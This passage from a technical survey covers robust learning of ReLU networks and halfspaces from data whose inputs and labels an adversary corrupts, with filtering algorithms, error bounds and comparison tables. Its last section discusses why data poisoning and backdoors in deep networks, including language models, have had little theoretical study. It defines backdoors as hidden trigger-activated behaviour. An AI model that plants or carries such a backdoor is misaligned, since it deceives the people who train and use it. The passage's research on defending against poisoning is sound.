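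The result for bounded covariance is enough to learn a single ReLU from corrupted inputs and labels. If w has length one and the clean labels are ReLU(w·x), the vectors yx have mean w/2, with variance 5/4 along w and 1/2 in every perpendicular direction. A robust estimate of their mean is therefore within order √η of w/2. Doubling it gives a weight vector within order √η of w, and the resulting ReLU has squared error of order η. If the hidden constant is 1, η = 0.01 gives an error of about 0.025, or 5% of the target's average squared output.

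The filter also stops the attack from the previous section, in which 1% of the examples had label 5 and inputs of length 32 in a common direction u. Their vectors yx have length 158 and raise the variance along u to about 250, so the filter detects them immediately.

Filtering works for a single ReLU because the average of yx determines the whole function. For a sum of several ReLUs, that average is ½Σβᵢwᵢ, which doesn't identify the individual units. The higher moments that separate the units are much harder to protect from corruption.

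### Fitting lines and polynomials to corrupted data

Regression does not need such an identity. *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression* (Klivans, Kothari and Meka, 2018) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear and polynomial regression when an adversary corrupts both inputs and labels. The algorithm looks for a subset containing a fraction 1 − η of the sample and a linear function that fits the subset well, rather than filtering.

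The clean examples that survive form such a subset, so a good fit exists. But a bad function might fit another subset even better. Suppose η = 0.01 and a linear function fits 99% of the corrupted sample perfectly. It then agrees with at least 98% of the clean sample but could be badly wrong on the rest.

Whether this can happen depends on the inputs. Let x₁ be 10 on 1% of the inputs and 0 on the rest. An adversary can replace every example with x₁ = 10, and the data then contain no information about the coefficient of x₁. To exclude such cases, Klivans and colleagues require the inputs to be hypercontractive, which means that for some constant C and every vector v,

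E[(v·x)⁴] ≤ C²·(E[(v·x)²])²

A Gaussian satisfies this with C² = 3, while x₁ in the example needs C² = 100. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any 2% of Gaussian inputs contribute at most √0.02 × √3 ≈ 24% of the average of (v·x)². If two linear functions agree on the other 98% and v is their difference, then v·x is zero on those inputs, so the whole average comes from the 2%. Since the 2% can contribute at most 24% of the average, the average must be zero and the functions are identical.

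Searching over all subsets is NP-hard in general, so the algorithm solves a convex relaxation. The relaxed solution need not correspond to an actual subset, but it satisfies every inequality that has a short sum-of-squares proof. Klivans and colleagues therefore require the inputs to be *certifiably* hypercontractive, meaning that the right side of the hypercontractivity inequality minus the left must be a sum of squares of polynomials in v. With C² = 3, this difference is zero for Gaussian inputs and 2Σvᵢ⁴ for random ±1 inputs, which is a sum of squares because vᵢ⁴ = (vᵢ²)².

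The algorithm works for η below a constant that depends on C. Its loss on clean data is at most (1 + O(√η)) times that of the best linear function, plus a term of order √η that depends on the fourth moment of the best function's errors. Klivans and colleagues prove that the dependence on √η is optimal under this assumption. If the clean labels are exactly linear, both terms are zero and the algorithm can make its error arbitrarily small, even with a constant fraction of corrupted examples. This is impossible for classification, because two different halfspaces can agree on 99% of the inputs, while two different linear functions differ on almost every Gaussian input.

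### Iterative polynomial filtering

Classifiers need polynomials of higher degree. As with the kernel learners, fake inputs of ordinary length can ruin the fit if they point along the target's weight vector w. The best cubic approximation to the sign of a Gaussian variable t is about 1.2t − 0.13t³. At t = 30 it is about −3,555, although the correct label is 1. If 1% of the sample has w·x = 30, those inputs add about 36 to the cubic's average absolute error, so regression will instead return a polynomial that fits the fake points.

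In their 2025 work on iterative filtering, Klivans and colleagues remove such inputs before fitting. The learner has the corrupted sample and a reference sample of clean inputs without labels. If the inputs are Gaussian, it can generate the reference sample itself. After discarding the most extreme inputs, the filter repeats three steps:

1. Among polynomials whose average absolute value is tiny on the reference sample, find the one with the largest average on the remaining data.
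2. If that average is small, stop.
3. Otherwise, choose a threshold that at least twice as large a share of the data exceeds as of the reference sample, and remove the data points above it.

A suitable threshold always exists. The average absolute value of a polynomial is the sum, over all thresholds, of the fraction of points above each one. If the fraction of data points above each threshold were always less than twice the reference fraction, the data's average would be at most about twice the tiny reference average, and the filter would have stopped in step 2. The choice of threshold also ensures that clean points make up at most half of the points removed, up to a small error.

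Each search in step 1 is a convex problem. A polynomial of degree ℓ in d variables has up to (d + 1)^ℓ coefficients, so the running time is polynomial in d^ℓ.

*Learning Constant-Depth Circuits in Malicious Noise Models* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) used an earlier version of the filter for Boolean circuits. That version was limited to non-negative polynomials, so it needed sandwiching polynomials, a pair with one above the target and one below it at every input, that are close together on average. The 2025 version allows negative values, so one polynomial that is close to the target on average is enough.

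### Why the remaining outliers do little harm

After filtering, the learner fits a polynomial to the labels by minimising the absolute error. It then chooses the best cut-off and predicts each label by whether the polynomial's value is above or below it. The filter may have left many fake points in the data, so the proof has to show that these points do not make the polynomial p, which is close to the target f, appear to fit poorly.

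It uses the polynomial q = p² − 1. Since f is always 1 or −1, f² = 1 and

q = p² − f² = (p − f)(p + f)

The first factor is small on average, so q has a tiny average absolute value on clean inputs, and the filter can keep the average of q small on the remaining data. Suppose that fake points make up 1% of the data, and that the total of q over the remaining points is at most 0.0001 per example. If the clean points contribute at least −0.0001, the average of q over the fake points is at most 0.02. The average of p² over the fake points is then at most 1.02, so p is typically no larger than about 1.01. Even with the wrong label, a fake point then adds about 2 to the total absolute error. Taking the sign with the best cut-off halves this bound, so each fake point accounts for about one mistake.

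The 2η + ε guarantee follows by counting. Each fake point left in the data accounts for about one mistake, and for each fake point the filter removes, it also removes at most about one clean point. Together these account for an error of η. The clean points that the adversary deleted account for another η.

For real-valued outputs, f² is not a known constant, so the filter has no polynomial like p² − 1 to check. It can still check p², but its guarantee is multiplicative. With the settings Klivans and colleagues use, a polynomial's total over the filtered data, divided by the sample size, is at most eight times its average absolute value on clean inputs. If that average is 0.001, as it might be for p² − 1, the bound is 0.008. For a polynomial p close to a single ReLU, p² averages about 0.5, so the bound is 4. The fake points could then increase the best polynomial's loss by several times the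 target's average squared output.

Hypercontractivity can replace the missing step, as in the 2018 regression algorithm, but the corruption rate it tolerates falls quickly as the degree increases. For polynomials of degree ℓ in Gaussian inputs, C grows to 3^ℓ, and the proof of Klivans, Kothari and Meka requires 2C√η < 0.9. The table applies this condition to a single ReLU with clipped labels.

| Degree | Squared error of the best polynomial | Corruption rate must be below |
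|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.0000004 |

A network that needs a polynomial of high degree can therefore tolerate almost no corruption by this method.

### When most of the data is fake

Klivans and colleagues use the same filter for heavy contamination, where the adversary may add more examples than the clean sample contains. If the sample is Q times as large as its clean part, they raise the factor in step 3 from 2 to 2Q/ε, which is 60 when Q = 3 and ε = 0.1. Clean points then make up only a small share of the points removed.

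The argument with p² − 1 no longer helps, because it allows about one mistake per fake point and the fake points may be the majority. The learner must instead do well on every example, clean or fake, that the best classifier in the class labels correctly. Klivans and colleagues use sandwiching polynomials again, since the gap between the upper and lower polynomials bounds the approximation error at every input, including fake ones. This gap is also a polynomial and has a small average on clean inputs, so the filter limits it on the remaining data. The resulting error is Q·opt + ε, where opt is again the best classifier's error on the whole sample.

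Ordinary polynomial approximation is not enough to handle heavy contamination. Monotone functions of ±1 inputs, which never switch from 1 to −1 when an input coordinate increases, are an example. Polynomials of degree about √d/ε approximate them, so a learner can handle bounded contamination in time 2^O(√d) at a fixed ε. But Klivans and colleagues show that under heavy contamination with Q = 2, every learner needs 2^Ω(d) examples to learn these functions.

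In their proof, the true function is constant, and the adversary adds an equal number of random inputs with the opposite label. Monotonicity restricts the labels of two inputs only if one is at least as large as the other in every coordinate. At d = 1000, the probability that this holds for two random inputs is about 10⁻¹²⁵. Some monotone function therefore fits the whole sample, so opt is zero, but the learner cannot determine which half is genuine.

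### From 2η to η

In September 2026, Klivans and colleagues reduced the error under bounded contamination to η + ε, building on a criterion from Blanc's work. For every classifier c in the class, the learner estimates what fraction of the data the adversary must have corrupted if c were the target. It then looks for a randomized classifier whose error against each c is at most that estimate plus ε. If c agrees with 99% of the labels and the inputs look clean, the estimate is about 1% for c and about 99% for the opposite classifier −c. The estimate for the true target is at most about η, so the randomized classifier's error against it is at most about η + ε.

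Blanc proved that such a classifier exists, and Klivans and colleagues find it by online optimization, a method for making repeated decisions that do nearly as well on average as the best fixed choice. In the version for an abstract class, the learner keeps a weighted mixture of classifiers and does the following in each round:

1. Predict with the majority vote of the mixture.
2. For each classifier c, calculate how far the vote's error against c exceeds the corruption estimate for c.
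3. Shift weight towards the classifiers with the largest excess.

A lemma by Blanc shows that the average excess over the current mixture is at most about ε. The online method guarantees that, averaged over many rounds, no single classifier has a much larger excess than the mixtures did. This includes the true target, even though the learner never finds out which classifier is the target. The learner outputs the vote from a randomly chosen round, and the error of that vote against the target is at most η + ε.

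In this version, the learner needs a subroutine that finds the best classifier in the class for any labelled data set. It calls the subroutine a number of times proportional to 1/ε⁴. The constant is large, so at ε = 0.1 the algorithm runs for about 8 × 10¹³ rounds. Even for halfspaces, the subroutine's problem is NP-hard in the worst case.

The second version replaces the mixture with a low-degree polynomial, so it doesn't need the subroutine. Filtering the data once at the start doesn't seem to give a sharp enough bound, so the learner filters again in every round, with weights that depend on the current polynomial. Repeated filtering doesn't use up the clean data because, apart from a small initial loss, the total number of clean points removed never exceeds the number of fake ones. An earlier draft needed sandwiching polynomials. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed the proof that ordinary approximating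 polynomials are enough, and Klivans and colleagues checked it.

For Gaussian inputs or random ±1 inputs, the theorem and earlier SQ lower bounds together imply that if a natural binary class has an efficient agnostic SQ learner, it can also be learned efficiently when the inputs are corrupted too. The lower bounds show that such a learner can exist only if low-degree polynomials approximate the class in absolute error. Klivans and colleagues prove that these polynomials are also enough for learning under bounded contamination.

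The conversion can greatly increase the running time. If polynomials of degree ℓ suffice, agnostic learning takes time d^O(ℓ), while the general theorem for contamination gives d^O(ℓ²/ε⁴). For ℓ = 10 and ε = 0.1, the exponents are 10 and a million, up to constant factors. For classes whose labels rarely change when the input moves slightly, a more careful argument removes most of this gap, but the argument still requires a polynomial q for which q² − 1 is small on average.

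### Running times for halfspaces

The careful argument applies to halfspaces and functions of several halfspaces. The table gives the running times for error η + ε with Gaussian inputs, leaving out logarithmic factors in the exponent. The last column sets hidden constants to 1 and uses natural logarithms.

| Class | Running time | Exponent of d at k = 10, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One halfspace | d^(1/ε²) | 100 |
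| Intersections of k halfspaces | d^(log k/ε²) | 230 |
| Arbitrary functions of k halfspaces | d^(k²/ε²) | 10,000 |

The 2025 algorithm's exponent for intersections was (log k)/ε⁸, or about 230 million in the same example. For heavy contamination, the exponent is Q²k⁶/ε⁴ for intersections and Q²k⁴4^k/ε⁴ for arbitrary functions.

Faster algorithms have weaker error guarantees. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* achieves an error of η^O(1) + ε when the clean inputs are random ±1 vectors. Its proof for adversarial labels gives an exponent of 1/25, which may not be the best possible. With that exponent, even if the hidden constant is 1, the bound drops below 0.1 only when fewer than one label in 10²⁵ is wrong. For intersections of k halfspaces under Gaussian inputs, Klivans and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm that, for fixed k and ε, runs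 in time polynomial in d, with an exponent that does not grow with k. Its error is of order k^(4/11)·η^(1/11), up to logarithmic factors.

### What this means for networks

The results for functions of halfspaces apply to networks with a binary output whose first hidden layer consists of k threshold units. Each unit indicates only which side of a hyperplane the input lies on, so the output is a function of k halfspaces, however many layers follow. With Gaussian inputs and bounded contamination, a learner can therefore reach error η + ε in time d^(k²/ε²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

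A network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and a threshold at the output involves more halfspaces. If it has k hidden units, k halfspaces determine which of them are active. For each of up to 2^k patterns of activity, the weighted sum at the output is linear, and one more halfspace determines its sign. Ten hidden units give up to 1,034 halfspaces, and at ε = 0.1 the exponent is about 100 million. The bound is still polynomial in d for a fixed network. This does not contradict the hardness results for clean data, because those results concern networks that grow with d.

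For a real-valued output, these theorems give only a weak guarantee. Suppose the target's outputs lie between 0 and M. The learner can choose a grid of values t, use the binary algorithm to predict whether the output exceeds each t, and add up the answers. If the grid is fine enough, the average absolute error is at most about M·(η + ε). For a single ReLU, each threshold t defines one halfspace. If we clip the ReLU's output at M = 5 and take η = ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.1, compared with an average output of 0.40. But because outputs can be as large as 5, an average absolute error of 0.1 allows an average squared error of up to 0.5, which is no better than always predicting zero.

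The estimate based on the mean of yx does much better for a single ReLU, because it bounds the size of the errors as well as how often they occur. It relies on Gaussian inputs and a ReLU with no bias. For random ±1 inputs, the 2025 work on the hypercube leaves open whether its fully polynomial method for halfspaces extends to other activation functions.

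## Robustness guarantees for whole networks

Most proved guarantees for networks with more than one ReLU and real-valued outputs cover adversarial changes to labels but not to inputs, and they weaken as the networks become more general. For networks with one hidden layer and positive output weights, a polynomial-time learner can handle arbitrary labels, but its error bound grows with the number of units. For networks with several hidden layers, a general theorem covers arbitrary labels, but its known application to ReLU networks assumes clean labels.

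### Arbitrary labels with positive output weights

Besides the result for labels that are correct on average, Zheng proves a theorem for arbitrary labels with a bounded average square. The inputs and the class of networks are the same: Gaussian inputs, and positive sums of k ReLUs whose output weights add up to at most 1. As before, g(x) is the average label at x and V is the variance of the labels around g. Let A be the smallest average of (g(x) − f(x))² that any network f in the class achieves. In time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε, and without knowing V or A, the algorithm returns a positive sum of O(k·log(2/ε)) ReLUs whose squared loss is at most

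V + C·k³·log^4.5(2k/ε)·A + ε

for some constant C. Since OPT = V + A, the loss is within a factor of about k³ of OPT, up to logarithms. The bound with V is stronger than that, because the large factor multiplies only A.

Suppose a network in the class produced the labels, and an adversary then raises 1% of them by 1. If the adversary raises every label in a region that contains 1% of the inputs, A can be as large as 0.01. If it picks the 1% at random, the average label rises by only 0.01 everywhere, so A is at most 0.0001, and the remaining 0.0099 of the error is in V.

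The factor is large even for small networks. For k = 10, ε = 0.01 and C = 1, it is about 9 million. A network in this class has an average squared output of at most 1/2, so the bound improves on always predicting zero only if A is below about 5 × 10⁻⁸. An adversary that raises labels by 1 in a single region reaches this limit by changing one label in 18 million. If the factor were k³, without the logarithms, the adversary would have to change one in 2,000.

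A rough calculation shows where k³ comes from. Let ζ = √A. Hermite polynomials act like perpendicular unit vectors, so the adversary can shift all the moments of one degree by a combined distance of at most ζ, whatever the dimension d. Compressing the moments to k dimensions increases this error to about √k·ζ, and the learner can miss a unit whose output weight is smaller than that. If all k units have output weights just below this limit, the learner misses a total weight of about k·√k·ζ, which gives a squared error of order k³·ζ², or k³·A.

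The learner finds the directions of heavier units only approximately. Fitting ReLU(v·x) when the true unit is ReLU(w·x) gives a squared error of about 0.5·r², where r is the angle between v and w. Zheng therefore fits functions that equal u·x where v·x is positive and zero elsewhere, with u learned during the fit. With u = w, such a function is wrong only where v·x and w·x have opposite signs, and its squared error is about 0.2·r³. At an angle of 6° (r ≈ 0.1), the error is about 0.0002 instead of 0.005. The learner then converts these functions back into ReLUs with positive weights, and a penalty during the fit keeps the conversion accurate.

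### Networks with one shared filter

Karmakar, Mukherjee and Muthukumar (2020), in *Guarantees on Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks Under a Data Poisoning Attack*, study a network with one hidden layer of k units but only one unknown vector w, called a filter:

F(x) = (1/k)·Σ σ(w·Aᵢx)

The function σ is a ReLU or a leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs. The matrices Aᵢ are known and usually select parts of the input, as in a convolutional network with a single filter. With four input coordinates and a filter of length two, A₁x could be (x₁, x₂) and A₂x could be (x₃, x₄).

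This network is easier to learn because the average of yx determines w, as it does for a single ReLU. In the example with ReLUs and standard Gaussian inputs, that average is (w₁, w₂, w₁, w₂)/4. The learner uses the same kind of update as for a single ReLU, with a fixed matrix that converts each step to a vector with as many entries as the filter.

With probability β, the adversary can shift a label by up to θ. With probability 1 − δ, the learner recovers w to within θ/√(cδ), where c depends on the inputs and on β, and must be positive for the theorem to apply. For a single ReLU with standard Gaussian inputs, c is about 1/(β√d) − 1. The set-up allows attacks on every label, but at d = 1000, c is positive only if β is below about 3%. If β = 0.01, θ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the error in w is then at most 0.22. Karmakar and colleagues show that their trade-off between θ, accuracy and confidence is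 nearly optimal when the adversary attacks every label.

The theorem assumes clean inputs. But the average of yx determines w, so the filter for means from the previous section would also let us estimate w for this network from corrupted Gaussian inputs, as long as the average of the matrices Aᵢ has full rank. The error in w would be of order √η, as for a single ReLU.

### Networks that generate the data

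*Learning Distributions Generated by Single-Layer ReLU Networks* (Bulusu, Joseph and colleagues, 2022) studies data that are the outputs of a layer of ReLUs, with no labels to predict. The algorithm estimates the weight matrix and the non-negative biases from a sample in which fewer than a third of the points are arbitrary outliers. It uses gradient descent, with medians or trimmed means in place of plain averages. If a fraction p of the data is clean, it needs 1/p² + 1/(ε²p) samples to reach error ε, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Without those factors, that is about 110 samples for p = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, and the number hardly depends on the dimension.

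This bound cannot hold for arbitrarily small ε against every choice of outliers. Suppose the value of one output coordinate before the ReLU is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. With 10% outliers, an adversary can make the data look exactly the same for two biases that differ by 0.28, so no learner can guarantee an error below 0.14 for both.

### Several hidden layers with arbitrary labels

The main theorem in the 2025 work on real-valued multi-index models by Diakonikolas and colleagues allows adversarial labels and Gaussian inputs. It covers every class of functions that meets a condition on what an adversary can hide. Take any function f in the class, any subspace V, and any change to the labels that gives f a squared loss of at most OPT + ε. Then one of these must hold:

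- Some function of the projection onto V approximates f with squared error at most τ.
- For a noticeable fraction of positions in V, the inputs with that position and a given label have a moment of degree at most m that reveals a further relevant direction.

If the condition holds, the subspace search runs in time d^O(m)·2^poly(K/ε), where K is the dimension of the hidden subspace and the polynomial also depends on how strong the revealing moments are.

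With clean labels, the corresponding factor is 2^poly(K)·(1/ε)^O(K), which grows much more slowly as ε shrinks. With adversarial labels, the search must keep many more vectors. The proof guarantees only that each round finds at least one vector with a small component in the hidden subspace. Dividing each direction into 60 intervals gives about 10¹⁸ cells for 10 vectors and 10¹⁷⁸ for 100.

The introduction of the paper gives the error as τ + OPT + ε, but the formal theorem in the appendix has the weaker bound

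(√(τ + ε) + √OPT)² + ε

The hypothesis can be √τ away from f, and f can be √OPT away from the labels, so the two distances may add up. With τ = OPT = 0.01 and negligible ε, the formal bound is 0.04 rather than τ + OPT = 0.02.

The corollary for ReLU networks, which uses d²·2^O(K³Λ²/ε²) examples, assumes clean labels in both the main text and the appendix. Its proof shows that large labels reveal a missing direction when every label equals f(x). For adversarial labels, one would have to show that some moment still reveals a missing direction after any change the adversary is allowed to make. Until someone proves this for a useful τ, the general theorem gives no error bound for deep ReLU networks with adversarial labels.

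A much slower method, least-squares regression over polynomials of degree m, does give a robustness guarantee for whole networks. If the network f has Lipschitz constant Λ, the average squared length of its gradient is at most Λ². Under Gaussian inputs, this average equals the sum over all degrees q of q times the average square of f's degree-q Hermite part. The parts above degree m therefore have a total average square of at most Λ²/m, so the regression achieves a loss of at most (√OPT + Λ/√m)² + ε on arbitrary labels with a bounded average square.

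This works for any number of hidden layers, with or without biases. But with Λ = 1 and OPT = 0.01, bringing the loss within 0.1 of OPT requires a polynomial of degree 19, which has about 10⁴⁰ coefficients when d = 1000. The subspace search is attractive because the exponent of d in its running time need not grow as ε shrinks.

### Binary and multiclass outputs

In earlier work on classifiers, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved a similar theorem for functions with finitely many output values. Its error is τ + OPT + ε, where OPT is the fraction of labels that the best function in the class gets wrong. They also verified the theorem's condition for two classes of functions under adversarial labels.

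A multiclass linear classifier computes K weighted sums and returns the index of the largest. For these classifiers, the algorithm reaches error O(OPT) + ε with on the order of d·2^poly(K/ε) examples. An intersection of K halfspaces is a network with one hidden layer of K threshold units that outputs 1 only if all of them are active. For these networks, the algorithm's error is of order K·OPT + ε, up to logarithmic factors. When K = 10 and OPT = 0.001, K·OPT is 0.01. The earlier algorithm's error bound is of order OPT^(1/11) times a polynomial in K, and OPT^(1/11) alone is 0.53.

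Reaching OPT + ε is much harder. For multiclass linear classifiers and ε = 1/poly(K), every SQ algorithm has complexity d^Ω(K), even when a fixed random process, rather than an adversary, changes the labels. SQ learners don't face this difficulty when binary labels are flipped at random.

Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) reach error (1 + c)·OPT + ε, for any constant c > 0, when learning functions of K halfspaces over logconcave inputs. They name neural networks as an example of multi-index models, but their theorems cover only discrete outputs. The requirement that inputs be logconcave also rules out most corruption of inputs. For example, if an adversary moves 1% of Gaussian inputs to a distant cluster, the distribution has two peaks and is no longer logconcave.

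*Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) allows more general inputs. It requires that events that are rare under a Gaussian also be rare in the data: an event with Gaussian probability P must have probability at most P^(1/q)/σ in the data, for fixed q ≥ 1 and σ ≤ 1. The algorithm divides the space into thin regions where the data has nearly Gaussian moments along the unrestricted directions, and learns in each region.

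The error is again (1 + c)·OPT + ε. For arbitrary functions of k halfspaces, the exponent of d is about k⁵/c⁴, while the method for logconcave inputs has an exponent of order exp((k/c)⁴). For k = 2 and c = 0.5, these exponents are about 500 and 10¹¹¹, ignoring constants and logarithms.

This condition permits some fake inputs. Suppose 1% of the examples come from another distribution whose density is at most 100 times the Gaussian's everywhere. The mixture then satisfies the condition with q = 1 and σ = 1/2. The target is wrong on at most 1% of the data, so OPT is at most 0.01. Measuring the error on the clean distribution instead of the mixture adds at most another 0.01, for a total of at most (2 + c)·0.01 + ε. But if the adversary puts 1% of the inputs where w·x exceeds 30, then with q = 2 the condition requires σ to be below about 10⁻⁹⁷, which makes the running time impractically long.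 The contamination theorems for binary classes in the previous section cover such outliers and give a smaller error of η + ε.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also give a version for functions of halfspaces that can be run on data from any distribution. It may return no classifier, however, and an adversary who corrupts inputs can force this outcome. The "reliable" learners of the title address a different problem, in which one kind of mistake, such as a false negative, must be extremely rare. Their guarantee compares them only with classifiers that never make that mistake on the data. If an adversary mislabels a few points scattered over the whole space as positive, the only such classifier may be the one that always answers "positive".

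### Guarantees for training procedures

The algorithms described so far differ from ordinary training, which adjusts all the weights by gradient descent. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping Is Provably Robust to Label Noise for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019), an early result about ordinary training, covers very wide networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, trained on inputs that form well-separated clusters. All inputs in a cluster have the same true label, and an adversary changes a small fraction of the labels in each cluster.

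Gradient descent fits the average label of each cluster first. In a cluster of 100 points with 90 labels of 1 and 10 of −1, the average is 0.8, so the network predicts the correct label for all 100 points. The network fits the wrong labels only much later, so stopping early prevents it from fitting them. The argument fails if the adversary changes enough labels in one cluster to reverse its majority.

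Other methods discard suspicious examples during training. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) applies the filter for means to the gradients of the examples and tolerates corruption in both inputs and labels. If the clean gradients have variance at most s² in every direction, training ends at a point where the gradient of the clean loss has length of order s·√η. *Learning Deep Neural Networks under Agnostic Corrupted Supervision* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that discards the examples with the largest gradients at each step, and proves a similar kind of guarantee for corrupted labels.

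For a convex loss, a small gradient means that the loss is close to its minimum, but the loss of a neural network is not convex. If all the weights of a ReLU network without biases are zero, the network always outputs zero, and changing any single weight does not affect the output. The gradient is therefore exactly zero, although the network has learned nothing. An algorithm that is only guaranteed to find a near-stationary point could return this network even when trained on clean data.

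In *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models*, Talak, Georgiou and colleagues (2025) limit the influence of outliers by changing the loss. One option replaces an example's loss r with min(r, c), so an example with a loss above c no longer affects the gradient. The algorithm adjusts c during training. Talak and colleagues prove, with no assumption about the outliers, that losses of this kind enlarge the region of starting points from which training converges to an optimum for the outlier-free data. The starting point still matters, because if it is so poor that the clean examples also have losses above c, they have no effect either. In one experiment, they corrupted 80% of the training pixels and trained a network to reconstruct a scene from the images, and the network recovered the images.

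### A random network that fits the corrupted data

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) bounds the error of deep networks on new inputs, but for a learner that cannot be run in practice. The learner draws a network uniformly at random from all networks of width W with D hidden layers and bounded weights that fit every training label to within a small tolerance τ. The target is a smaller network of width w with ℓ hidden layers. The inputs are bounded but need not be Gaussian.

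With clean labels, the probability that the random network is wrong by more than τ on a new input is at most about w·ℓ·W·D/n for n examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof compares volumes in the space of weights. Let q be the fraction of this space in which the large network computes nearly the same function as the target. A network that is wrong with probability p fits n clean examples with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is above ln(1/q)/n, this is much smaller than q, so nearly all the networks that fit the data are wrong with probability at most p. Because a large network can contain the target in many ways, ln(1/q) is only about w·ℓ·W·D. For w = 10, ℓ = 3, W = 100 and D = 10, this is about 30,000, so the bound is 0.03 with a million examples.

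The adversary sees all the inputs, picks m examples and shifts their labels by a bounded amount. The random network must fit these wrong labels too. To show that such networks can still be accurate elsewhere, Madhow and Wang add narrow spikes to the target, one for each wrong label. A new input rarely falls on a spike if its first coordinate has a bounded density. The spikes need extra units, which raises the bound to about

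W·(w·D + m)·ℓ/n

In the example, 1,000 wrong labels in a million raise the bound from 0.03 to 0.33. With 10,000 wrong labels, or 1%, the bound exceeds 1 and is vacuous. If the depth D grows suitably with n, the bound improves to about W·η, but the corrupted fraction η must still be well below 1/W for the bound to be useful.

Drawing networks at random until one fits would take about 10^13,000 attempts in the clean example. A fast method for drawing a network that fits would also learn the deep networks that are hard to learn under cryptographic assumptions. The theorem shows that enough examples can outweigh a few wrong labels when learning a deep network, but it gives no efficient way to learn from them.

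### The guarantees side by side

The table leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors. "Any" means the number of hidden layers does not matter. The symbol d is the input dimension, except in the row for generated data, where it is the dimension of the data.

| Source or method | Hidden layers | Labels corrupted | Inputs corrupted | Running time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng | One, positive output weights | Arbitrarily | No | poly(d, k, 1/ε) | V + k³·A + ε |
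| Karmakar and colleagues | One, shared filter | By at most θ | No | Logarithmic number of updates | θ/√(cδ) in the filter |
| Bulusu and colleagues | One, generates the data | No labels | Fewer than a third of the data points | d²/p² + d²/(ε²p) | ε in the parameters |
| Polynomial regression | Any, Gaussian inputs | Arbitrarily | No | d^O(Λ²/ε²) | OPT + ε |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, real-valued outputs | Any, if the condition holds | Arbitrarily | No | d^O(m)·2^poly(K/ε) | (√(τ + ε) + √OPT)² + ε |
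| Diakonikolas and colleagues, finitely many outputs | Any, if the condition holds | Arbitrarily | No | d^O(m)·2^poly(K/ε) | τ + OPT + ε |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, functions of k halfspaces | Any, k threshold units in the first layer, binary output | Arbitrarily | Only without extreme outliers | d^(k⁵/c⁴) for fixed k, c and ε | (1 + c)·OPT + ε |
| Sever | Any | Arbitrarily | Yes | That of training with filtering | Small gradient, no bound on the loss |
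| Madhow and Wang | ℓ | m labels, by a bounded amount | No | Not feasible | W·(w·D + m)·ℓ/n |
| Kernel fit on the unit ball | Any | Arbitrarily | Yes | Exponential in a power of 1/ε | 2η + ε |
| **No direct theorem** | **Two or more, real-valued output, Gaussian inputs** | **Arbitrarily** | **Yes** | **Empty** | **Empty** |

The table's empty cells are for the running time and error of learning a real-valued network with several hidden layers when an adversary corrupts both the Gaussian inputs and the labels. Two bounds from earlier sections nearly cover this case, but the kernel fit needs inputs of bounded length, and learning a separate classifier for each output threshold gives an error bound that grows with the range of the outputs.

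## Why training-data corruption has been studied less for deep networks

Experimenters have corrupted the training data of many deep networks, including language models with 13 billion parameters. Security researchers call this data poisoning. But there are few theorems about learning deep networks from corrupted data, and there are several possible reasons for this.

### How large the gap is

In 2025, Klivans and colleagues wrote that theorists knew relatively little about supervised learning from contaminated data, especially with binary labels, despite great progress on unsupervised problems such as estimating a mean. Klivans and colleagues made the same comparison in 2026, but neither remark is about deep networks. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) is more relevant, as it describes most work on backdoor attacks as driven by engineering rather than theory. Poisoning the training data is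 one way to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger.

Paper counts suggest that poisoning also received less attention than attacks on test inputs. Nicholas Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Waseda's continuation of the list, which uses a classifier to select papers, had added 2,806 by September 2026. For poisoning, *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) found no more than 30 papers with both "poisoning attack" and "supervised learning" in the title or abstract, though thousands contained the terms elsewhere in their records. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reviewed more than 80 papers.

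These figures are not directly comparable. A search for those two phrases misses papers that use only the word "backdoor", and both surveys date from early 2022. The review *SoK* (2025) found very few defences against backdoors before 2020 and a marked rise from 2021.

### More attention to test inputs

In 2013, researchers reported that changes too small to see could make a network label a picture of a school bus as an ostrich. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) noted that most recent work on the security of machine learning concerned such test-time attacks, and that poisoning was less well studied and harder to work on. A poisoning attack depends on the whole training set, while a test-time attack depends only on the finished model. Adversarial training, a common defence that trains a network on deliberately altered inputs, had no counterpart for poisoning.

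Some later work has the same emphasis. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) covers altered inputs, changes in the input distribution, and prompts that bypass a language model's safeguards, but has no chapter on corrupted training data.

However, the theory of corrupted training data is much older than the interest in adversarial examples. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) traces it to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. The filter for estimating high-dimensional means appeared in 2016, when adversarial examples were already a popular topic. Competition for attention from adversarial examples may explain why few deep-learning researchers took up the theory of poisoning, but not why theorists who already studied corruption worked mostly on means, linear functions and halfspaces.

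### No clean algorithm to build on

Those theorists had a technical reason to avoid networks. To estimate a mean from clean data, one takes the average, so all the difficulty comes from the corruption. ReLU networks are hard to learn even from clean data. Nobody had a fully polynomial algorithm even for positive sums of ReLUs until October 2026, and under cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn some deeper networks. A robust learner must also work on clean data, so it faces the same difficulties.

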